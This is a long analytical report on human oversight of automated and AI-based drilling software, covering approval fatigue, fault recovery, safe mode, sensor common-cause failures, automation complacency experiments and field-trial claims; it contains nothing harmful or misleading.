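Approval buttons have similar weaknesses. If the software asked for approval every two minutes, the driller would have to answer 360 times in a 12-hour shift. At 30 seconds each, the checks would take three hours. Markussen and colleagues expect people in such jobs to become "button pushers" who can no longer monitor the system properly. Asking for approval only when a change is large or unusual would leave more time for each decision, but the software might misjudge which changes are unusual.

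Time to review a recommendation is of little use if the driller has nothing to check it against. A driller who sees only the values the software used can find an arithmetic error or an unreasonable target, but not a faulty measurement. The driller also needs the authority to reject the recommendation. A contractor that measures crews by how often they follow the software, or asks for a written justification only when they reject its advice, makes approval the easier choice.

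Designers also have to decide what happens when the driller doesn't answer. If the recommendation is to add weight to the bit, the software can safely leave the setting alone. If a kick is under way, waiting lets more fluid into the well, so a system that acts unless the driller objects may be safer.

Instead of accepting or rejecting a single recommendation, an operator can compare several. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, a tool for electricity grid control rooms that presents evidence for and against a range of actions. On a rig, a similar tool could show "raise the pump rate", "slow the drilling" and "keep the current settings" side by side, with the expected pressure and hole cleaning for each. This would suit an engineer planning the next few hours, but a driller facing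 a sudden blockage would have little time to compare options.

### Fault detection, isolation and recovery

Some events develop too fast for a person to approve a response first. Fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR) is software that detects an abnormal condition, identifies the fault's type and location, and tries to return the operation to normal. NORCE's version also includes mitigation, which is immediate action to keep the problem from getting worse. The software continuously calculates upper and lower limits for three readings and responds when a reading goes outside its limits.

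| Reading outside its limits | Immediate response | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Hook load | Move the string in the opposite direction until the bit moves | Raise and lower the string while pumping and rotating |
| Torque | Stop rotating, unwind the string and lift the bit | Move the string without rotation, restart rotation in steps, then raise and lower the string |
| Pump pressure | Reduce the pump rate to a preset value and lift the bit if it is on the bottom | Find a pump rate the well can tolerate, then raise and lower the string to break up the blockage |

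The software responds to high pump pressure in stages because it has to check how the well reacts to a lower flow before going further. If the hole is too blocked for any circulation, the software stops the pumps. It relies on pump pressure at the surface because readings from deep in the well usually arrive too slowly. A blockage inside the drill string therefore triggers the same response, although it doesn't endanger the rock.

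*Drilling Process Protection*, by D-WIS, an industry group that works on connecting drilling software, notes that these functions also operate when people control the machines. A driller may therefore see the pumps slow down without having touched them. Unless the screen shows which reading caused this, the driller might raise the pump rate again and work against the protection.

Different companies may also supply the rig's control system and the software that works with it. Cayeux, Macpherson and colleagues (2023), in *Drilling Systems Automation*, argue that the rig's own control system has to handle the fastest events. But that system may lack the information to detect them correctly, so outside software has to supply it with changing limits without a person in between. Suppliers build these functions differently, and the paper proposes a common format in which the control system can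 report its capabilities. The format would help outside software connect, but it cannot show that the software's limits are right for the well.

### Why stopping everything can be dangerous

Shutting down the machines after a fault can start an accident in a well, though it is safe in many factories. Suppose the rock in the earlier example contains fluid at 36 megapascals. With the pumps running at 2,000 litres a minute, the mud and friction together exert 36.8 megapascals and hold the fluid back. When the pumps stop, the pressure falls to 35.3 megapascals and fluid can enter the well. In managed pressure drilling (MPD), the crew or the software would tighten a valve at the surface to replace the pressure lost from friction. A shutdown that stopped the pumps and left the valve open would remove that protection too.

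Stopping also leaves the pipe motionless, so it can stick to the wall of the hole, and the mud begins to gel, which makes restarting riskier. But continuing can be just as dangerous, because pumping against a blockage may fracture the rock. The right holding state depends on what was happening when the fault occurred.

Safe Mode Management is NORCE's method for choosing a safe state and returning control to the driller. One part of the software tracks the condition of the well and the current operation, and another chooses suitable actions. A loss of communication, an equipment failure or an unsuccessful recovery can trigger safe mode. For example, the system goes into safe mode if raising and lowering the string fails to bring the hook load back to normal.

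The temporary state should not make conditions in the well worse before the driller has time to take over. If communication fails during routine drilling, this might mean lifting the bit off the bottom while the mud keeps flowing and the pipe keeps turning, so that no new cuttings form and the mud continues to clear the old ones. For a kick, the crew would instead have to stop the pumps and close the well.

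For *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, Johnsen and Park (2025) reviewed accidents and interviewed experts in several industries. They concluded that people can need ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis. In ten minutes, a kick of half a barrel a minute adds 5 barrels to the well, and a kick of 10 barrels a minute adds 100. A holding state that is safe for ten minutes during a communication failure may therefore be unsafe if the software has missed a kick.

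Before taking over, the driller needs to know what failed, which readings are still reliable and what the software has already tried. The driller also needs to know whether the bit is on the bottom, how fast the pumps are running and whether the string is still twisted, because a string with trapped torque can spin when released. The screen should also show how long the holding state is likely to remain safe and which automatic limits will still apply under manual control.

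The driller may have had little practice at taking control. Drilling Contractor (2024) describes the "leftover principle", by which designers automate what they can and leave people the tasks that are too rare or too complex to automate. Safe mode may therefore hand the well to the driller just when the software has failed to solve a difficult problem. Havtil's *Audit report Equinor og Transocean* adds that users do not always understand the assumptions behind an automated action, which can make it hard to take control when the system fails. Regular manual drilling and simulator practice would help, but crews would have to accept slower work on some days.

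NORCE tested its autonomous decision-making software on a virtual rig. The software drilled more aggressively when conditions were good and became more cautious as they worsened. The test is useful evidence about the software's decisions, but it does not show how quickly or how well drillers take over from safe mode.

### Three constructed scenarios

The paper that Havtil summarised uses three "what if" scenarios to show where oversight could fail. The researchers constructed the scenarios rather than taking them from incidents or experiments, so they don't show how often such failures happen. Havtil describes them only briefly, and the figures and examples below are added for illustration.

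In the planning scenario, a tool based on a language model produces a drilling plan with errors, and its users do not understand the model's limitations. Suppose the plan gives the fracture pressure as 39 megapascals instead of 38. If nobody notices, the wrong value becomes a limit in the safe operating envelope, and the software will enforce it. The mistake is easiest to catch during planning, because engineers usually have days to review a plan. They would need to check the figure against the original pressure tests, since rereading a well-written plan might not reveal the error.

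Another scenario has an autonomous system making decisions from uncertain data while the driller has too little insight to intervene in time. The method in *Autonomous Decision-Making While Drilling* shows how this could happen. The software looks for the series of actions with the lowest

expected time = time to carry out the actions + Σ (probability of each problem × time to fix it)

Suppose a fast plan takes 10 hours and has a 10% chance of a stuck pipe, which would add 48 hours. Its expected time is 14.8 hours. A slower plan takes 12 hours and has a 2% chance of the same problem, so its expected time is 13.0 hours and the software picks it. If poor data leads the software to estimate a 2% risk for the fast plan too, that plan's expected time falls to 11.0 hours and the software picks it instead. A driller who sees only the new drilling speed cannot tell that the choice depends on this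 one probability.

Lost hours are a reasonable measure of stuck pipe, but they do not reflect the danger a blowout poses to people. NORCE left well control and managed pressure drilling out of its 2021 system, so that version does not have to compare the two problems. A system that covered those operations would need a separate safety limit that no time saving could override.

In the remaining scenario, a person supervises an AI-based MPD system but cannot see enough of the basis for its decisions, which reduces their situation awareness. Showing the supervisor the measurements and calculations would help if the software had misread the situation, but not if the measurements themselves were wrong.

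### When a person counts as a barrier

Because equipment and software will sometimes fail, Norwegian petroleum regulation requires independent barriers to stop a failure from becoming an accident. Markussen and colleagues apply this principle to AI. A person can override the software, switch to another control system or shut the operation down, but only after noticing that something is wrong. For this barrier to work regardless of why the software failed, the person must be able to detect the unsafe condition without relying on that software.

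The software may give no alarm, for example when the model's training data did not include the current conditions or the program contains an error. If an override runs on the same hardware as the AI, one failure could disable both, so the override is not an independent barrier.

Advice has an advantage over closed-loop control because the driller usually operates the machines through a separate control system, which still works if the advisory software fails. But if that control system raises no alarm, someone has to recognise the problem from the behaviour of the well. Markussen and colleagues therefore think that understanding the process deeply is usually more valuable than understanding the algorithm. Even an expert may miss a small deviation, and missing one matters most in wells with narrow pressure margins.

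Under the cited standards, analysts have to assume that control software not developed to a recognised safety-integrity level will have a dangerous undetected fault more than once every ten years. They should count a barrier that a person must activate as reducing the risk by a factor of ten at most. If such a fault occurred once every five years on each rig, human intervention would at best reduce dangerous outcomes to one every 50 years per rig, or one every two years across 25 rigs.

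A factor of ten also assumes that the driller can detect the fault and has time to act. If neither is true, the person provides no risk reduction. Markussen and colleagues recommend that the industry explore automatic detection of unsafe conditions, and note that introducing AI may require extra sensors and automatic activation where a person used to be enough.

### How one faulty sensor can mislead everyone

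Suppose an advisory system for MPD is meant to keep the pressure at the surface valve at 3.0 megapascals, and the sensor there begins to read 1.0 megapascal too high. The software reads 4.0 and recommends opening the valve, explaining that the pressure is above target. The driller checks the display, which uses the same sensor, and approves. The reading returns to 3.0, so the advice appears to have worked. The true pressure is now 2.0 megapascals, and the pressure all the way down the well is 1.0 megapascal lower than anyone believes. If the safety margin was 0.8 megapascals, fluid can enter the well.

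Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one fault defeats several safeguards at once. The driller had a reason for the recommendation, a chance to refuse it and a measurement of the result, but all three depended on one sensor. Markussen and colleagues suggest comparing the AI's results with process measurements or with the results of a system that uses another technology. The table applies several such checks to this example.

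| Check | Result after the valve opens | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Second model using the same sensor | Agrees with the first model | It repeats the sensor's error |
| Second pressure sensor at the valve | Reads 2.0 while the first reads 3.0 | A blocked connection or a calibration mistake may affect both |
| Pump pressure | Falls by about 1.0 | The crew may blame a leak or a worn pump |
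| Flow into and out of the well | Flow out exceeds flow in | The difference appears only after a kick has begun |
| Pressure gauge near the bit | Reads about 1.0 below the calculated value | Readings may arrive slowly or stop with the pumps |

A second model, based on physics, can help reveal faults in the first even when both use the same measurements. The two may disagree if the first has a programming error or lacks training data for the current rock. To expose a bad sensor, however, the second model needs at least one measurement from a different sensor. If the two sensors disagree, the crew needs a third source, such as pump pressure, to tell which is wrong.

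Automatic calibration can hide the disagreement between calculated and measured values. NORCE's drilling model uses a correction factor for friction in the annulus. The factor should be 1 in perfect conditions, and a lower value may mean the hole is wider than expected. A similar correction in an MPD model could attribute the missing 1.0 megapascal of pump pressure to a wider hole. The two values would then match again, and the warning would disappear. The system would preserve some of the evidence if it showed the driller or an onshore engineer how far the correction had moved and limited how far it could move without a review.

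Software can also look for contradictions between measurements. Drilling Contractor's *As drilling automation advances, building in cybersecurity resilience must remain core consideration* describes drilling automation that combines such a check with safe mode, and suggests that it could also help against cyberattacks if the attackers have not compromised the check itself. Mihai told Havtil that systems from different suppliers may assess the same situation differently, and that the open question is how to detect and flag this automatically. The check's tolerance is hard to choose. If pump pressure normally varies by 0.5 megapascals, a limit of 0.3 would cause constant false alarms, while a limit of 1.5 would miss the fault in this example.

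Once the software has found a contradiction, safe mode must not depend on the doubtful reading. If it kept adjusting the valve to hold the faulty sensor's reading at 3.0 megapascals, it would keep the well pressure too low while the driller looked for the problem. Keeping the valve and the pump rate fixed would stop the software from responding to the sensor's error, but it would not restore the lost pressure. The crew would still need to check immediately whether fluid was entering the well.

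## Why people stop checking, and what simulator experiments show

In the example of the faulty pressure sensor, the crew could have caught the error by comparing the valve reading with the pump pressure. But they would have had to do so while the software, the display and the recommendation all agreed. Psychologists have long studied why people check automation less when it usually works. The strongest experiments come from aviation and shipping, because researchers working with drilling simulators have mostly measured how effectively people monitor a well, not how they respond to advice.

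### Misuse, disuse and the automation conundrum

Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley defined the terms commonly used for these problems in *Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse* (1997). They called over-reliance "misuse" and contrasted it with "disuse", which often follows false alarms. By "abuse" they meant managers and designers automating a task without considering how this will affect the people who supervise it. A driller's failure to check a reading may therefore stem from a manager's or designer's decision, such as giving the driller more screens to watch.

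Drillers can over-rely on software without being lazy. Their attention is limited, so it is sensible to give less of it to a system that is nearly always right and more to a pump that keeps failing. But they learn how reliable the software is on ordinary days, and that experience is a poor guide to how it will behave in unfamiliar rock. Practice may not solve this problem. *Experimental Set-Up for Evaluating Operator Performance through Operations Control Room Simulation* (Ramos, Ramos and colleagues, 2023) cites a review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which found complacency in experts as well as novices and found that simple training did not remove it.

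Mica Endsley, a specialist in situation awareness, calls the wider problem the automation conundrum. As *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) summarises it, more reliable automation makes people less vigilant and less aware of what the system is doing, and so less able to step in when it fails. The paper also cites research on automated cars in which people needed about 27 seconds to recover from another task before they could take control.

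But more reliable automation also fails less often, so people could be safer overall even if they are less prepared for each failure. Whether they are safer depends on how much less they check and how serious the remaining failures are.

### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) argues that oversight is effective only if the person overseeing the system meets four conditions. The definitions in the table follow *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025). The drilling examples are illustrative.

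| Condition | Meaning | How it could fail on a rig |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The means to intervene | An onshore engineer sees signs of a kick but cannot reach the driller |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise a risk and reduce it | The only pressure reading comes from the faulty sensor |
| Self-control | Being in charge of one's own actions | A driller late in a long shift is too tired to take in the screen |
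| Fitting intentions | Motivation to do the job properly | The contractor rewards crews for following the software, so the driller approves everything |

A better display mainly improves what an engineer knows, but it doesn't help one who lacks the authority to stop the pumps. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that giving people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm creates an illusion of control.

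Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three increasingly demanding aims for oversight. In a handover, the person takes over when the software fails or reaches its limits. Error detection requires the person to notice that the software's output is inadequate and decide whether to override it. Synergy requires the person to reject bad advice and accept good advice, ideally well enough that the person and software together do better than either alone. An experiment on one aim is weak evidence about the others. For example, a driller who takes over quickly when an alarm sounds may still accept a wrong recommendation that arrives without one.

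### A model of checking

A simple formula shows how checking affects the errors that get through. Suppose advice is wrong with probability e. A person checks a share q of all recommendations and catches a share c of the errors among those checked. Then

remaining error = e(1 − qc)

If 5% of the advice is wrong and the person catches 60% of the errors in the advice they check, 2% of recommendations remain wrong when they check everything (q = 1). When they check one in five (q = 0.2), 4.4% remain wrong. In rare conditions that the software handles badly, half its advice might be wrong. In that case, 20% of recommendations remain wrong with full checking and 44% with one check in five.

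Now suppose the supplier improves the software, so that only 1% of its advice is wrong in ordinary conditions. The software is no better in rare conditions, which account for one recommendation in a hundred. The driller, who now sees few mistakes, goes from checking every recommendation to checking one in five. The table shows how many errors go undetected in 10,000 recommendations.

| Conditions | Old software, everything checked | New software, one in five checked |
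|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (9,900 recommendations) | 198 | 87 |
| Rare (100 recommendations) | 20 | 44 |
| Total | 218 | 131 |

Total errors fall by 40%, but errors in rare conditions more than double. The new arrangement does more harm overall than the old one if an error in rare conditions is more than about 4.6 times as harmful as an ordinary one. On a rig it easily could be, since an ordinary error might mean an hour of slow drilling, while one in rare conditions might leave the pipe stuck for two days.

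A short trial would probably miss the change. Among 500 recommendations, about five would come from rare conditions, and the expected number of uncaught errors among those five would rise from one to about two.

The formula also implies a limit on how much a better explanation can help. If the driller checks only one recommendation in five, 80% of the errors would still get through, even if the explanation exposed every error to anyone who read it.

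All these figures are invented, and the model omits things that could change the result. A driller who notices the well behaving oddly may go back to checking everything, which would bring the errors in rare conditions down to 20. But unfamiliar errors may be harder to catch, so c could fall just when e rises. The model also omits good advice that the driller wrongly rejects. Experiments are needed to find out whether people check less, and whether they notice when they should check more.

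### What researchers have tested in drilling

The earliest of these drilling studies, *Drilling Automation: Potential for Human Error* (Iversen and colleagues, 2013), concerns conventional automation. It examines mode confusion, in which an automated system behaves unexpectedly and its user does not realise or understand what it is doing. It gives the example of a Gripen fighter that crashed on a test flight in the 1980s because the pilot and the aircraft's computer were both trying to correct the same instability.

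Their drilling example is a driller who pumps heavier mud into a well and relies on automatic pressure control to keep the flow low enough, without having entered the new mud's properties. In the previous section's hypothetical well, which has a fracture pressure of 38 megapascals, this mistake could crack the rock. With mud of 1,200 kilograms per cubic metre, the highest safe pump rate was about 2,700 litres a minute. Once mud of 1,240 kilograms per cubic metre fills the well, the limit falls to about 2,000. Software that still assumed the old mud would allow 2,700, and the pressure would reach about 39.2 megapascals.

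Iversen and colleagues developed a way to find such traps by model checking, in which a program searches the possible states of a system for ones that break a rule. They ran their test cases in a virtual drilling environment at IRIS, a Norwegian research institute that is now part of NORCE. Model checking is good at finding confusing situations that could arise, so that designers can remove them, but it cannot estimate how often drillers would get into them or how quickly they would get out.

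A master's thesis, *The Influence of Automation on Human Error in Managed Pressure Drilling* (2014), analysed a Halliburton system on paper, task by task. During normal drilling, software controlled the valve and the pump that hold pressure on the well. When the well began losing mud, people controlled both by hand, and tasks moved repeatedly between the driller and a separate pressure-control operator. A mistake by either could leave the well short of mud and start a kick. People therefore took over in the kind of rare conditions where the model above gives the highest rate of uncaught errors. The thesis identifies possible mistakes but did not test people performing the tasks under time pressure.

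Experiments with people in drilling simulators have mostly studied situation awareness. *Situational Awareness Measurement In A Simulation-based Training Framework* (Raza and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which 13 engineering students went through a simulated well-control incident. The researchers collected knowledge tests, voice recordings, checklist scores, surveys and eye-tracking data. Students who knew the current state of the well, such as the pressure readings and the depth of the bit, did better at limiting the blowout.

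This supports the idea that people need up-to-date knowledge before they can intervene. But knowledge and performance may both reflect general ability, so the result does not prove that showing people the readings would improve their response. With 13 participants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so weaker effects could easily go undetected. Students who have never run a rig may also look at different things than drillers do.

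A University of Oklahoma study tested a wider range of people, from novices to those with over ten years' experience (Robinson, 2018, *OU study indicates potential for real-time eye tracking*). More than 20 participants watched data from a real North Sea incident in which a power failure stopped both mud pumps and fluid entered the well. The researchers recorded whether participants looked at the rising gas reading, the pump pressure and the flow in and out. Raj Kiran, one of the researchers, said some "were not looking at the places they needed to be looking at". In a comparison of two participants, the one who identified the abnormal readings had looked at them longer and more often.

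In the checking model, eye tracking gives a rough measure of q, since a person who never looks at a gauge cannot be checking it. It is a weaker measure of c, because someone can look at a reading and misunderstand it. The Oklahoma task made looking easier than it would be on a rig, because it lasted five minutes and the researchers had asked participants to report anything abnormal. Kiran suggested that a future system could sound an alarm when a driller neglects a gauge, but he also said that drillers already have so many alarms that they start to ignore them.

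In another simulator study, at Texas A&M University, Peres and colleagues measured heart rate and self-reported awareness while participants drilled or moved pipe, according to Vital Record's *On alert operator factors that influence rig safety*. Some scenarios contained a kick or a loss of mud and others contained no failure, which is useful because participants could not be certain that something would go wrong. JPT's *Automation Reduces Human Error in Influx Detection and Well Control* describes stress tests on drillers that guided the design of software to help detect a kick and close the well. IOGP, an association of oil and gas producers, tested eye-tracking equipment in a well-control simulator with two participants, which is too few to show how drillers behave.

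People may also treat automation differently when nothing is at stake. *Eye-tracking study shows trends in drillers' task engagement and loads*, in Drilling Contractor, reports that drillers paid less visual attention to automatic drilling in simulators than on live rigs, where they still monitored it closely. A simulator could therefore exaggerate over-reliance. Telling participants to look for faults has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

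Ramos and colleagues proposed an experiment that would measure reliance more directly, though on a refinery boiler instead of a well. They published the proposal before running the experiment. Participants would keep the boiler's water level within limits while an alarm worked correctly long enough to earn their trust. Then the alarm would fail silently as the water level left its limits. The level gauge and the trend line would still be correct, so anyone who looked could see the problem. This is a good design because it separates people who did not check from people who could not check.

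### Pilots with an incomplete adviser

The best evidence on wrong recommendations comes from *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), which tested 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots used software that helps choose another airport when a flight cannot reach its destination, and each pilot used one of four versions. One version recommended up to three airports after an emergency began. Another gave continuous support, marking possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight without recommending any. A third combined the two, and the last displayed the same airport data with no marks or recommendations. The software's advice came from a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand, not from machine learning.

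In the scenario that tested reliance, Hamburg airport had closed and the software recommended Hanover. Hanover was a good choice by the software's criteria, but those did not include traffic, and other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert there and fill it up. The researchers had told the pilots that the software used only the information in its table. They counted a pilot as over-reliant for choosing Hanover without considering the traffic.

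| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Rejected Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No AI support | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The difference between 1 and 6 of 8 is unlikely to be due to chance. However, two pilots without AI support avoided Hanover for other reasons, such as Berlin being closer, and did not mention traffic. The recommendation may therefore have both made pilots less likely to think about traffic and drawn them towards the airport where overlooking it mattered.

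The evidence that continuous support reduces over-reliance is weaker. With groups of eight, a gap as large as 6 versus 3 would arise by chance about one time in six. Continuous support itself also influenced pilots. The software marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, and many pilots found the red hard to ignore even though they judged the runways safe.

Recommendations did not save time compared with continuous support either. In a medical emergency over the sea, pilots with both forms of support decided 82 seconds faster on average than pilots with only recommendations, though the statistical evidence was borderline. Many of the pilots with both had already picked an airport in case of an emergency, so they used the recommendation to confirm their plan. Pilots with only recommendations had to start by checking the software's choice. The advantage was smaller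 after an engine failure, because pilots spent several minutes securing the engine and the aircraft had moved on by the time they chose an airport.

Drilling software that ignores hole cleaning could give similarly incomplete advice. A driller who checked only torque, vibration and drilling speed might approve more weight on the bit, just as the pilots checked weather and runways but not traffic. In the model, q is high because the person checks, but the check cannot catch the error.

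The pilots' error rate may not apply to drilling. They worked alone, although airline pilots normally work in pairs. They only had to name an airport, not fly there, and faced no consequences for a bad choice. The session also lasted only about 90 minutes, so it could not show how reliance changes over months of mostly good advice.

### Taking over after an interruption

A driller who returns from a radio call to find an alarm sounding has to work out what has changed. van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018), in *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, studied this task in dynamic positioning, the computer control that uses thrusters to hold a floating vessel in place. Floating drilling rigs use it to stay above the well.

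The 22 participants were students with no experience of the work. They watched nine values, including wind strength, thruster power and distance from the target position, in 12 scenarios of about five minutes. In half of the scenarios, the researchers gave them another task for about two minutes. Then an alarm sounded, and participants had to pick one of six responses, from "OK" to detaching the vessel. In some scenarios, arrows on the screen marked the values that had risen or fallen significantly.

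Without the arrows, participants chose correctly 80% of the time when they had watched throughout and 58% of the time after an interruption. With the arrows, interrupted participants chose correctly 78% of the time. They still took 24 seconds to respond, compared with 26 without the arrows and 15 for people who had watched throughout. According to the researchers, the arrows showed what had changed but did not help people remember what they had been doing.

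The arrows did not help people who worked without interruption. Their accuracy was 70% with the arrows and 80% without, a difference that could be due to chance. A drilling display could therefore summarize recent changes when the driller returns to it, instead of constantly marking every change.

This experiment tests a handover rather than the detection of silent failures, because an alarm always signalled when participants had to act. The arrows were always accurate, so the results cannot show how many people would have trusted a wrong one. Choosing a button in a quiet room is also much easier than regaining control of a vessel or a well.

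### Explanations and other forms of support

Designers often try to reduce over-reliance by having the software explain its advice. Zhang and colleagues review earlier experiments and find that explanations can increase blind trust, even among experts, although in some experiments they reduced over-reliance under particular conditions. Showing the model's confidence has worked more consistently, but only if that confidence is accurate. The drilling-speed model described earlier would have misled a driller, because its narrow range implied high confidence but missed nearly all the measured values.

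Seventeen of the 32 pilots asked what the software took into account, for example whether its fuel figure included the final reserve. Only three asked why it had recommended a particular airport. For a driller, a short note that a recommendation doesn't account for cuttings might be more useful than a chart showing how the model weighs torque against speed.

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they see the answer. The software might withhold its recommendation until the user has made a choice, or impose a short wait. In experiments, this has reduced over-reliance, but users dislike it and get no help while they are deciding. It would suit an engineer reviewing a stuck pipe, who could write down a likely cause before opening the software's diagnosis, but the delay would be dangerous during a kick.

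Some of the pilots suggested the same thing, based on their training. One compared it to a captain who doesn't name a preferred airport until the first officer has proposed one, so that the first officer's view stays independent.

Software can also help with part of a decision without making it. Zhang and colleagues describe a tool that directs pathologists to parts of an image that may contain a tumour but doesn't show how the model classified them. Its designers set it to miss as few tumours as possible, so a pathologist who finds nothing in the marked areas can be fairly sure that the rest of the image is clear. A proposed redesign of a sepsis tool would suggest which laboratory test would most reduce the doctor's uncertainty. In drilling, the equivalent test would be the flow check proposed earlier for falling pump pressure.

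Checking everything by hand is impractical. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, groups of computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check how an AI system built on OpenAI's o4-mini had graded 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Others looked for the kinds of mistake the system tended to make or concentrated on borderline cases. The researchers wanted to learn what people need from an oversight screen, so they did not measure how many wrong grades people accepted. But the workshops suggest that requiring people to check everything can exhaust their motivation to check.

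### Testing drillers with wrong advice

None of these drilling studies measured how often drillers follow wrong advice from an AI system. The pilots are the closest comparison, but their adviser did not use machine learning. Research on remedies is also limited. Saghafian, Sætren and colleagues (2025), in *Human Factors and Design Principles for Safe Remote Operations*, reviewed nine papers on automation and remote work in the petroleum industry and found little empirical evidence about specific design measures.

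A direct test would give professional drillers several hours of good advice, followed by one wrong recommendation that an independent reading contradicts. For example, the software could attribute falling pump pressure to a leak while the level in the mud tanks rises. Another group would need to work on the same well without advice, because some drillers would misread it anyway. Eye tracking could show whether drillers who followed the wrong advice never looked at the tank level, or looked at it and still accepted the software's diagnosis.

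Such a test would need many drillers. After one wrong recommendation, a driller will be watching for the next, so each person can provide only one natural response. If 20% of drillers made the mistake without advice and 40% made it with advice, researchers would need about 80 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, whereas Zhang and colleagues had eight.

Well-control courses might make this affordable, since drillers already attend them regularly and practise in simulators. Instructors could add a wrong recommendation to an ordinary exercise and record what each driller did. The result would probably understate over-reliance, because drillers on a course expect a kick. On a rig with the better kick detector described earlier, a driller might work twelve shifts between alerts.

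## Results from field trials and fleet deployments

Companies that put drilling software on working rigs usually measure speed, cost or workload. They seldom measure how often crews catch mistakes in the software's advice, so their results can show that the software is useful but are weaker evidence about oversight. Many of the results also come from comparing wells that differed in more than the software.

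### More rigs per engineer at ADNOC

In August 2026, ADNOC (2026) announced that its monitoring platform, built on SLB software, covered more than 120 rigs on land and offshore. According to the announcement, the platform reduces engineering effort by 30–40% and lets engineers support two to three times more rigs "while maintaining effective oversight". ADNOC says it also shortens incident response by 4 to 12 hours and helps avoid one or two days of downtime, but does not specify whether that is per incident, per well or per year. The announcement gives no baselines or method for any of these figures. SLB (2026) attributes them to ADNOC, so ADNOC appears to have calculated them. The National's *Adnoc and SLB to use AI to cut workload across 120 rigs* (2026) describes the cut in workload as "expected", so it is unclear how much of it has been measured.

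The figures for effort and for rigs are hard to reconcile. A 30–40% saving in effort lets an engineer cover only 1.4 to 1.7 times as many rigs in the same hours. Covering twice as many requires spending 50% less time on each, and covering three times as many requires 67% less. The two figures may measure different things, for example if "effort" includes planning and "support" means only monitoring. Otherwise, the engineers are working longer hours, or each rig is getting less attention for reasons other than the time saved.

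In an invented case, an engineer on a 12-hour shift follows four rigs, each producing six alerts per shift. The engineer spends half the shift on alerts, which allows 15 minutes for each of the 24. With ten rigs, there are 60 alerts and 6 minutes for each. Even if software took over all the engineer's other work, each of the 60 alerts would get only 12 minutes.

Filtering could make up the difference by removing 36 of the 60 alerts. If all 36 were false, the engineer would lose nothing. But a filter that picked them at random would also remove 60% of the real ones without the engineer knowing. To find out how good the filter is, the company would have to keep the removed alerts and later compare them with what happened in the wells.

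Averages also don't show how often two or more rigs need help at once. If each of four rigs needs an engineer's full attention 2% of the time, independently of the others, at least two will need it simultaneously for about 20 hours in a year of round-the-clock cover. With ten rigs, the total is about 140 hours.

ADNOC may still be right that oversight remains effective. Some analyses that used to take engineers a full day now take minutes, which frees time they can spend watching wells. Better evidence would compare the share of developing problems that engineers caught, and how soon they called the rig, before and after the change. The reported 4 to 12 hour reduction in response time comes closest to this. But those responses must have taken at least that long before, so the figure can only cover slow problems, not kicks, which a crew has to deal with in minutes.

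### Sidetracks in the North Sea

A technical sidetrack is a new path drilled around a section of hole that the crew has lost, for example because it could not free a stuck pipe. DigiWells summarises a talk by Eric Cayeux of NORCE on a monitoring system that crews had used for about ten years on more than 1,000 North Sea wells. The technical sidetrack rate for these wells was 9% instead of 30%. The supplier, Sekal, bases its monitoring on physical models, not machine learning. Abrahamsen's *Beyond the dashboard* describes three of these models, for hydraulics, mechanical forces and temperature. The software keeps calibrating them against live data.

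The comparison goes back at least to a NORCE announcement, *Drilling tool contributes to a significant reduction in carbon emissions* (2020), which gave the figures as 10% and 32%. The 32% came from the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, a government agency, and covered wells drilled in 2013–2016. The 10% covered more than 300 wells that used Sekal's DrillScene software in 2012–2019. NORCE, which developed the technology, does not name the directorate's publication or describe the wells in either group.

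Sekal gives a later version of these figures in its product listing with NORWEP, a Norwegian industry network. It reports that the sidetrack rate fell from 32% to below 10% across more than 420 wells, with savings of close to $700 million. If the software caused the whole fall, it prevented about 92 sidetracks, a saving of about $7.6 million each.

Chance cannot explain a difference this large, because with 300 wells, random variation would rarely move a 10% rate by more than about four percentage points. The choice of wells is a more serious problem. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Drilling production wells*, from the same agency under its present name, notes that companies can profit from picking easy targets, meaning fairly short wells with a simple shape. Suppose that 10% of easy wells and 50% of difficult ones need a sidetrack. A country where 45% of wells are easy would have a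 rate of 32%, while a group in which 80% are easy would have a rate of 18% without any new software. That 14-point difference is more than half of the reported improvement.

The comparison could instead understate how many sidetracks the software prevented, if companies bought the monitoring mainly for difficult wells. The gap would also look smaller than it is if the national average includes some of the DrillScene wells.

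The periods compared also seem to differ. The 30% in the talk looks like a rounded form of the 2013–2016 figure, while the 1,000 wells probably include many later ones. If so, the comparison counts any general improvement since 2016 as an effect of the software. Rates can change for more than one reason. In the United Kingdom, the Oil and Gas Authority's *Wells Insight Report 2021* (2021) recorded fewer mechanical sidetracks and less non-productive time in 2020 than in 2019.

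The rate of mechanical sidetracks depends on how it is defined. The North Sea Transition Authority's *UKCS Wells Insights Report 2026* (2026) counts 38 development wellbores drilled in British waters in 2025, including six mechanical sidetracks. The sidetracks make up 16% of all the wellbores, or equal 19% of the total if they are left out of it. *Fifty Ways to Leave Your Wellbore*, a study of about 6,500 North American wells, warns that without a robust baseline it is difficult to judge whether measures against sidetracks work.

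DrillScene plausibly prevents some sidetracks, because it can warn a crew about a build-up of cuttings before the pipe sticks, but the published comparison does not show how many. A better comparison would match wells by field, year, hole size and inclination. Researchers could probably make one, since the directorate's figure must rest on records of individual wells.

### Faster drilling, and compared with what

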